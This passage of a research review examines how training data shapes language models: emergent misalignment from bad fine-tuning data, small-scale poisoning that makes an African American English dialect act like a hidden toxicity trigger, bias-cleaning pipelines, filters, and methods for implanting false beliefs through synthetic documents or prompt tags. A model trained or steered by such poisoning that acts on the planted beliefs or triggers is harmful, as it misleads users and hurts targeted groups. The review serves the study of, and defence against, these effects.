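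Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find a threshold by fine-tuning GPT-4o on finance, health, legal and coding sets that were 10 to 90 per cent correct. They write in the abstract that 10 to 25 per cent of bad data "dramatically" harms performance in the field used for fine-tuning, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amount insignificant. Performance in finance, health and law rose sharply as correct answers went from 10 to 25 per cent of the set, then levelled off. Misbehaviour outside the field became noticeable only when more than 75 per cent of the answers were wrong.

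The study is weak evidence for any particular threshold, partly because the researchers used the original GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, as their example of 100 per cent correct data. Fine-tuning can lower performance by itself, so a proper control would have been a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers. Two of the three researchers also work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company with a commercial interest in careful data checking.

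In most of these experiments, researchers instructed language models to write the bad answers, so the advice is far more consistently bad than honest mistakes would be. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect with ordinary human-written data. But the result does not depend on one company's model. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) also reports emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after training on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat.

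### Harm to speakers of one dialect

False or hostile text can also affect one group of users more than others. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with a toxic, stereotyped reply. They then scored the toxicity of the models' replies to the same prompts in AAVE and Standard American English (SAE).

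| Harmful items | Ordinary items | 1B model: AAVE | 1B model: SAE | 3B model: AAVE | 3B model: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that even minimal exposure significantly raises toxicity for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and more so in larger models, but their figures are less consistent. With 15,000 ordinary items, 200 harmful ones made the smaller model very toxic but barely affected the larger one, which had been most toxic with only 50. Repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

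The clearest result is the gap between dialects at the highest doses. AAVE acts much like a hidden trigger, probably because the ordinary instructions contained little of it to counter the harmful examples. A developer who tested such a model only in standard English would miss most of the harm.

### Why percentages do not carry over between stages

A percentage means little without the size of the text it refers to.

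| Training text | Total tokens | 0.001% of it |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining for the smaller DeepSeek V4 model | 32 trillion | 320 million |
| A large specialised corpus | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| A fine-tuning set | 5 million | 50 |

In the specialised corpus, 0.001 per cent would be about 200 articles as long as those Alber and colleagues used. In the fine-tuning set it would be a sentence or two, and no experiment described here suggests that so little text could matter. Percentages from the fine-tuning set do not carry over to the specialised corpus either. A quarter of the fine-tuning set is 1.25 million tokens, which would be only 0.0125 per cent of that corpus.

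Two training stages with the same number of tokens are not necessarily equivalent, because fine-tuning usually comes last and there may be no later training to weaken its effect.

The results are more consistent when compared by the share of text on the same point that was false. The table covers only the text in each experiment's own training run.

| Experiment | False share of all the text | False share of text on the same point | What the researchers counted |
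|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% | Perhaps 1% | Harmful medical passages |
| Churina and colleagues | 10–100% | 10–100% | Preference for the false answer |
| Souly and colleagues | Very small | 100% | Response to a hidden trigger |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.76% | 100% | False claims in summaries and briefings |
| Wang and colleagues, health | 25% | 25% | Malicious answers on many subjects |
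| Paulo and colleagues | 100% | 100% | Misaligned answers on many subjects |

Small amounts of false text had large effects when little or nothing contradicted them, but the effect was smaller or required much more false text when true text was plentiful. This may help explain why Gracia found no sign that a legal model had learned the uncorrected errors in EU law, since each error was a single passage that other copies of the law might contradict. It is also a reason to take seriously the support share that Jia and colleagues calculated for medical claims.

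For pretraining, then, a developer should look for facts that are misstated in most of the documents that mention them, instead of aiming for one overall error rate. Obscure subjects need particular attention because a few bad documents could be most of what the corpus contains on them. But when Churina and colleagues gave every fact the same proportion of false statements, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones.

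Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check closely. When 5 per cent of the answers were bad, a model's internal activity changed before its behaviour did, so it is risky to wait for visible misbehaviour before checking. If 5 per cent of a set is bad, a reviewer who reads 59 randomly chosen items has a 95 per cent chance of coming across at least one bad answer. If 1 per cent is bad, the reviewer would need to read 299 items for the same chance.

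## Whether repairing the corpus repairs the model

Removing bad text from a corpus may not improve a model, even though adding bad text can make one worse. Developers usually fine-tune a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens, and a cleaner fine-tuning set may not undo what it learned. Even when filters remove the bad text, they also delete good text.

### A cleaner dataset with mixed results

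Görge and colleagues tested this on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 proposes words for each group, and a person removes the unsuitable ones. For gender, this left 142 pairs.
2. A program counts these words, scores the imbalance and marks every sentence that contains one.
3. One language model picks out possible stereotypes among the marked sentences. A second notes features such as how far each sentence generalises, and a formula turns these into a strength score. The program deletes the strongest stereotypes, which came to 13,452 sentences for gender.
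4. The program swaps group terms in the remaining sentences until the groups are closer to balance.

The table compares basic swapping with the team's more careful version. An imbalance score of 0 means equal shares. The last two columns show how often the program made the right decision in 100 sentences that a person checked, including decisions to leave a sentence alone.

| Attribute | Imbalance before | After basic swaps | After careful swaps | Basic swaps correct | Careful swaps correct |
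|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

Careful swapping worked well for gender. For age and religion, it barely changed the balance, while basic swapping improved the balance but made many errors. Writers reveal a person's sex in passing, through pronouns, but they seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the sentence.

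The team then fine-tuned three open models (0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters) on 18.7 million tokens of the text cleaned for gender. They also trained matched controls on a similar amount of the original text, which many earlier studies had not done. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the careful swaps.

| Test | Best score | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Cleaned text |
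|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (general ability) | 100% | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |
| RedditBias (different treatment of groups in Reddit comments) | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (hurtful completions) | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (preference for stereotyped sentences) | 50% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| BBQ (stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions) | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |

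The model trained on cleaned text did better on all four tests of bias than it had before fine-tuning. But the control did even better on three of them, so most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Across all three models, training on cleaned text beat the control in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten stereotypically female occupations and ten stereotypically male ones. In the 8-billion-parameter control, about 60 per cent of the gendered words were female for the female occupations and 20 per cent for the male ones. In the model trained on cleaned text, the figures were 74 and 47 per cent. The team calls the rise for female occupations overcorrection and attributes it partly to the swaps, which only replaced male terms with female ones.

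The gap between the two groups of occupations, arguably a better measure of stereotyping, fell from 40 points to 27, and in the smaller models from 53 to 36 and from 55 to 30. The fall from 55 to 30 is less impressive than it looks, because female words had already reached 95 per cent for the female occupations and could hardly rise further. Still, the cleaned text changed the models in a way that the standard tests mostly did not detect.

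### Three explanations

One explanation is that models learn stereotypes in pretraining and fine-tuning on a small clean dataset does not remove them. Görge and colleagues point out that deleting stereotypes from a fine-tuning set gives the model no examples that contradict them.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, bias rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and changed little overall after that, even during instruction training. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if the words in the stereotype appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

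Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They measured 32 biases, mostly errors of reasoning such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, but the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The two original models also differed in design, so their pretraining text may not fully explain the result.

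Later training can matter more than these results suggest. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that total measured bias in Olmo-3-7B rose from 17.8 per cent after pretraining to 51.5 per cent after the final stage. Almost all of the increase was in what the paper calls shallow bias, while deep bias rose from 9.8 to 12.6 per cent.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to reduce bias during pretraining, but their comparison of 25 pretraining datasets offers little evidence that changing the data would do so. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of documents by quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs bias score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Some of this may be chance, since ten smaller models trained on the same data with different random seeds varied by 3.94 points on the same test and by 19.44 points on its questions about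 physical appearance. The datasets also differed in source and quality, and nobody had designed them to reduce bias.

A second explanation is that the benchmarks measure something other than what the cleaning changed. Görge and colleagues mainly changed how often men and women appear. CrowS-Pairs, however, compares the probabilities of two sentences, and HONEST detects hurtful words. Even tests of the same kind of bias can give conflicting results. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit posts, scores for racial bias moved in opposite directions on two benchmarks.

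The third explanation is that the models were fine-tuned too little. Even over ten passes, the 18.7 million tokens are a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Görge and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. They chose it partly because it preserves what a model has already learned, which may include stereotypes.

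Soetan doubts that rebalancing the training data would be enough, because most of the significant associations in ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, went in the opposite direction from the word counts in those notes. But ClinicalBERT started as a general model, so the associations may come from its earlier training text, which rebalancing the notes would not change.

### An experiment to separate them

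Researchers could test all three explanations with a small open model whose pretraining corpus is public. They would pretrain some copies on cleaned text and others on the original text, then fine-tune the copies pretrained on the original on 20 million, 200 million and 2 billion tokens of cleaned text, with a matched control for each amount. They would evaluate every copy on the standard benchmarks and on a direct test, such as the one on occupations.

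| Explanation | Effect of cleaning the pretraining text | Effect of more cleaned fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the bias | Less bias on both kinds of test | Little change at any amount |
| Too little fine-tuning | Less bias on both kinds of test | Less bias as the amount grows |
| The benchmarks measure something else | Less bias only on the direct test | Less bias only on the direct test |

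More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results would be mixed. The team should also train one copy of the model on text with extra stereotypes. If that copy's benchmark scores did not get worse, the benchmarks would be unlikely to detect an improvement either.

Each condition would need several training runs. Across the ten models with different seeds that Yahia and colleagues tested, CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of runs per condition would be about

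n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.21 / 2)² ≈ 5.7

or six in practice. Görge and colleagues used a fixed seed, so the 2.2-point gap on CrowS-Pairs between their cleaned text and the control could be chance.

### Medicine, law and hiring

Recent studies in these fields do show large changes in bias, but mostly from something other than rebalancing the text.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rank the urgency of children's cases in emergency departments. The researchers added one detail to each case, such as the family having no insurance, and told the models to ignore such details. The general model Qwen2.5-7B changed its ranking in 16.02 per cent of tests. A copy fine-tuned on about 117,000 ordinary triage cases, without rebalancing the data, did so in 5.27 per cent. Learning the task well may make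 a model less sensitive to irrelevant details. However, a model that gave every child the same ranking would never change its answer, so a low rate does not show that a model is fair or accurate.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to imitate triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital. When they changed only the patient's sex, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male one to get a less urgent score. The gap disappeared when they retrained the model on records with the signs of sex removed. This was almost inevitable, because the model could no longer easily tell the two versions apart. Removing these signs also deprives the model of information that a doctor may need, for instance when a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant.

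Legal training documents usually describe a case from the prosecutor's point of view, and most end in a guilty verdict. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, report that adding synthetic cases of innocence in earlier work improved overall accuracy without removing the bias towards guilt. They instead had a second model argue for the defence at each step of the reasoning. This lowered the false guilty rate to 16.69 per cent, from 82.93 per cent for the best earlier method. A court would also need to know how often the system would wrongly acquit guilty defendants, which this rate does not measure.

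*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests 14 models on matched pairs of CVs. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. None of the later models favoured them, and some reversed the gap. The paper suggests that changes in training after pretraining may explain the change. Developers probably changed their pretraining data between generations too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

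Changing the data or its weighting has reduced narrower faults. When Ye and colleagues corrected the stored answers to medical risk calculations, a model trained on them got better at those calculations. Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the group for which their models had performed worst. Both teams tested the same thing they had tried to fix. A hospital that rebalances its notes on heart failure should likewise test the model on women with heart failure, as well as on any general benchmark of stereotypes.

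### What filters discard

The best-known example of a harmful filter comes from C4, a collection of web pages released by Google researchers, who cleaned it partly by deleting any page with a word on a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this had also removed harmless text by and about minorities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that such lists remove non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, as well as innocent mentions of body parts. A medical corpus would need to keep those mentions of body parts.

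Classifiers that score the quality of writing can also be biased. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of the filter used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores were a poor guide to factual accuracy.

Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters on recent web text, including the C4 blocklist and the toxicity classifier used for Dolma. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. Another of the filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The Dolma classifier flagged a harmless description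 of how to examine a wart.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters had flagged. The true share of mistaken flags may well be lower, because the sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on. The students also disagreed with each other on about 15 per cent of the judgements. Even so, a developer should read a sample of what a filter removes before trusting the filter. Stranisci and colleagues also want developers to publish how often their word lists flag text about each group.

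Filtering can also leave a dialect underrepresented. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which evaluates 16 filters, reports that African American Language is better represented in the unfiltered part of C4. If a developer filters out most of a dialect, a few hostile examples in later training may have a large effect, as they did in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues.

Filters can discard too much text and still leave in what they were meant to remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most harmful sentences remained after quality filtering, so developers can't rely on a quality filter to remove them.

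### The case for keeping some bad text

Some researchers argue that a model needs to have seen slurs or falsehoods to recognise and avoid them. The main evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

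As the 4chan share rose, the models got better at detecting toxic text but also produced more of it. The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which means finding the internal activity linked to toxicity and shifting it while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Method | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
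|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

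Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. A value near 0 means that the concept barely overlaps with any other. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, the entanglement of rare patterns fell as the team added more examples of them. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

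The benefit was large for steering but under 2 points for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering had little effect on either model's loss. Adding more than 10 per cent of 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, and Li and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models.

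Supporters of filtering can reply that the 4chan model is safe only while the correction stays in place. Li and colleagues themselves cite evidence that later fine-tuning can undo safety training, even by accident, and hospitals and law firms adapt models by fine-tuning them. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge removed by filtering was hard to put back. A model may also not need the bad text to behave well. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and could still train the model to respond to medical questions as they wanted. A developer can keep the slurs in the training data for a separate detector and leave them out of the main model's.

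The 4chan result may not apply to false medical claims. Toxic text has a recognisable vocabulary and tone, which probably helps a model form a distinct concept of it. A wrong dose looks just like a right one, so even a model trained on many wrong doses has no obvious way to learn which ones are wrong unless something in the text identifies them.

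## Whether labelling false text protects a model from it

Some researchers propose labelling false text with a warning, a correction or the name of its source instead of deleting it. They hope the model will then learn both the false claim and what is wrong with it. Labelling also looks safer than deletion when a detector makes mistakes, because the text stays in the corpus and a reviewer can remove a wrong label later.

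Labelling false text protects a model only if the model learns the label together with the claim. In the most direct tests so far, models trained on falsehoods with prominent warnings repeated the falsehoods almost as often as models trained on the same text without the warnings.

### False claims as a vaccine

The most optimistic proposal is "model immunisation". In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) suggest that 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens in a fine-tuning set should be false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They argue that misinformation has a recognisable style, with phrases such as "some experts believe" and references to studies that do not exist, and that a model can learn to reject this style as well as particular claims.

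To test this, they took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and correct answers. The claims made up exactly 5 per cent of the items, so the dose seems to be measured in items, not tokens. After fine-tuning on this mixture, four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76.0 per cent of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8 per cent. Their average score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1 to 52.5 per cent. The team also varied the dose for one model, Mistral-7B.

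| Share of labelled false claims | New false claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 per cent of false health claims, 68.5 per cent of false science claims and 61.8 per cent of false political claims. Some of the ability to reject false claims may therefore carry over to new subjects, but the paper doesn't give the rejection rates for these three subjects before training.

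These gains are hard to interpret without a matched control. The 0 per cent row is the original model with no fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the 30,609 ordinary questions. The team also did not train a copy on the corrections alone, which would have shown whether the false claims themselves contributed anything. The rejection test has a bigger flaw. It contains only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all. Adding 200 true claims in the same style to the test would have measured that risk.

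### Documents with warnings attached

Most false text in a corpus appears in articles and web pages, without a paired reply. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a disclaimer protects a model from such documents. For each false fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, about 20 million tokens. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The false facts ranged from the egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law) to the plausible (a golfer's decision about which tour to join).

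The team then began every document with a sentence saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both disclaimers made the model less likely to accept the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The model understood the disclaimers, since it easily identified the documents as false when the team asked whether they were trustworthy.

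In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) used much more prominent warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document about them with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated. For each claim, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents, then asked it 50 questions about the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

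| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning on documents that denied the claim within its own sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

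The warnings prevented only about 4 per cent of the rise in belief. Belief stayed similar when the team added a further warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Corrections, such as naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, helped much more, though they helped least with the most plausible claims. Sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" prevented the belief almost completely.

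The 7 per cent figure is for Brennan Holloway, an invented man who the documents said was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist in open answers but tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, because the repeated denials had linked his name to the profession. When the team left the words about dentistry out of the training objective, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent.

Other kinds of label, such as calling the claim fictional or giving it a 3 per cent chance of being true, did no better. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim still rose from 12.0 per cent to over 97 per cent with these labels. The warnings also failed for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, so the problem is not limited to one company's models.

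Warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning bad behaviour. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each introduced by a warning not to reply in this way. The model misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without warnings, although this was not true of some other models. Developers who keep hospital notes that demean patients should therefore be wary of relying on a warning at the top to stop a model from copying their tone.

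### Why a warning can fail

Part of the answer lies in the training objective. When a document contains a warning w followed by a claim c, next-word training raises

log p(c | w)

which is the log probability of the claim given that the warning came before it. A user's question q usually arrives without the warning, so the answer depends on p(c | q), and the objective has no term for that. A model could learn to write the claim only after a warning, or it could learn to write the claim everywhere. Both would fit the documents.

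Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict documents labelled as false without believing their claim. They trained a model on documents that described an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015 and repeatedly warned that the claim was false, along with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model's loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the questions, so it could predict the documents just as well while still denying the claim. But when the team continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

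They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards treating such claims as true, meaning a built-in preference for that solution over others that fit the data equally well. This describes the result more than it explains it, and they leave the origin of the bias to future work. One possible explanation is that models have seen few documents in which a long, detailed story follows a notice that all of it is false, so they have never learned what such a notice implies.

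A denial inside the sentence works differently because the model learns to produce the denial itself. Training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" raises the probability of "did not win" after his name, whether or not a warning came earlier. Language models have long struggled with negation, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) notes, so this is still worth testing for each model.

### What the model learns to write

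The good results for immunisation and the bad ones for warnings are less contradictory than they look, because the training text had different forms.

| Form of the training text | What the model practises writing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claim followed by a fact-checker's correction | The correction | More false claims rejected, but no matched control |
| Disclaimer at the top of a false document | The false document | Less belief in egregious facts only |
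| Warnings around every sentence with the claim | The warnings and the claim | Belief almost as high as without them |
| Denial in the same sentence | The denial | Little or no belief |
| Conversation whose prompt states the false facts and says to pretend they are true | Replies that assume the facts | No lasting belief |

The first four rows suggest that a label works when it is part of what the model learns to output about the claim. The label's distance from the claim matters for the same reason. A warning two paragraphs away leaves whole sentences that assert the falsehood uncontradicted, while a "not" within each sentence leaves no such assertions.

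The last row is the exception, because the model was trained to write falsehoods but did not adopt them. Slocum and colleagues used chat-style training and removed the instruction before testing. When they put a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents, it fully prevented belief only in the egregious facts. They think the chat instruction made the model play a role, so training changed the role but not the model's ordinary answers.

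A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contained the false facts, so the model could predict the replies by copying from it without storing the facts. An experiment that Mayne and colleagues left out of their paper supports this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model on the usual document as its reply. This prevented any increase in the model's belief in the claim.

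Using this format for all doubtful text can also teach a model to accept false statements in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used it deliberately to make a model accept whatever a tag in its prompt states. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a tag that stated its fact, and the tag did not count towards the loss. On simple questions about new false facts in the tag, the share of answers that accepted the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. False statements elsewhere in the system prompt also produced weaker internal signs of being false than in the original model. If anything, a hospital that gives its model retrieved documents needs the model to accept statements in its prompt less readily.

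### Naming the source instead of the error

A developer who doesn't know which claims are false can still record where each document came from. Metadata conditioning does this by putting each document's web address before its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called MeCo. For the first 90 per cent of pretraining, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and only the text after it counts towards the loss. The last 10 per cent leaves out the addresses so that the model learns to work without them. Omitting this last stage cut the average score on ten general tests to 50.3 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for ordinary training.

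With that stage included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7 per cent after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33 per cent less data. Adding a web address to the prompt can also steer the model. With no examples in the prompt, it answered 60.9 per cent of common-sense questions correctly when given a trivia site's address, 53.6 per cent when given 4chan's, and 54.7 per cent with no address.

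The model had evidently learned that text from the two sites differs, but that does not mean it had learned to discount what 4chan users claim. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the addresses mainly serve to group documents. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may simply organise the text better without learning which groups are good. The result with random strings is consistent with both explanations, because a model could learn to discount text marked with a random string as easily as text marked with an address. The tests measured general ability and toxicity, so they do not show whether a false claim from a bad site had less influence.

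A model that had learned exactly which site makes which claim could still repeat the false ones. If the prompt contains no web address, the best prediction averages over the sources, so the model would give a wrong dose about as often as that dose appears in the training text, just as it would without labels. The labels help only if the prompt includes a trusted site's address or if later training teaches the model to answer as reliable sites do.

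Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared two labels for training pages, the web address and a quality score from 0 to 5 for how educational the page is. In models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, addresses sped up training, but quality scores gave no clear benefit, and combining the two removed the advantage of the addresses. The team also failed to reproduce MeCo's gains, possibly because they used different data and tests. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that finer quality scores do speed up training. An educational page can still be wrong, and neither result concerns false claims.

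In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used labels to tell a model where a statement applies. They trained models on news articles headed by the web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the school year starts. They paired each of 1,700 questions with two countries and counted how often the model preferred the right answer for both. All the models in the table received the country and continent in the prompt.

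| Parameters | Trained without location labels | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The gains are modest, and most of them seem to come from the web address alone. Labels also could not make up for missing text. The models were worse at predicting articles from a continent if none of their training articles came from there. MAPLE is more relevant to lost context than to misinformation, because both answers to each question are true somewhere. A legal corpus covering several countries could use such labels to distinguish each country's rules, and a medical one could record which hospital a finding came from.

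Neither MeCo nor MAPLE shows that models learn to distrust a bad source. The best evidence that they can comes from an artificial experiment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a person. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training set always agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other. The team then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any questions about them. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their statements had carried the reliable tag.

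The difference was small, though it held over 20 runs and was larger in bigger models. In one test, the model learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag, which the team could not explain. The effect also weakened as the tags matched the truth less consistently, and few real websites are always right or always wrong. Slocum and colleagues used more realistic documents and found that belief did not depend on whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

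The bad tag in the alias experiment probably mattered because it predicted contradictions elsewhere in the training text. A warning without such support gives the model little basis for treating the text after it differently. Mayne and colleagues tried to provide this support on a small scale by adding documents that plainly described other claims as false, but the results were mixed or negative.

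### Fact-checks, retractions and debunking articles

Medical and legal corpora already contain a lot of false text that is labelled as false. A retracted article often stays online with a notice above the unchanged text, which is almost exactly the format that failed. Cutting long documents into pieces makes the problem worse, because a retraction notice usually appears only at the top. Fan and colleagues used pieces of 4,096 tokens and repeated the label on each one. If a developer cut a 10,000-token article into three pieces without repeating the notice, two of them would have no label.

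Mayne and colleagues saw signs of this problem in rough early tests on real retracted papers. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's findings when asked about the subject but described the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These cases are hard to interpret because the model may also have trained on a copy from before the retraction.

The safest treatment depends on how the text is written.

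| Text | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Retracted article under a notice | Delete the article and keep a short account of the retraction |
| Fact-check that quotes a claim and gives the verdict later | Rewrite it so that the denial and the true version are in the same sentence as the claim |
| Debunking article that denies each claim directly | Keep it |
| Law with a separate notice of correction | Replace the wrong wording |
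| Old rule that is still of historical interest | Put the dates in the sentence that states the rule |

A rewritten retraction has to be accurate about what the journal withdrew. For example, it could say "The trial did not show that the drug halves deaths, because nobody could verify its data." The statement "The drug does not halve deaths" may be false, since a drug can work even if one trial of it was fraudulent. If the journal retracted an article for plagiarism, the developer could instead keep the source the article copied.

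A developer should not delete everything that mentions a false claim, because documents that deny it in plain sentences can counteract those that assert it. In a run described by Mayne and colleagues, half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it directly, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero.

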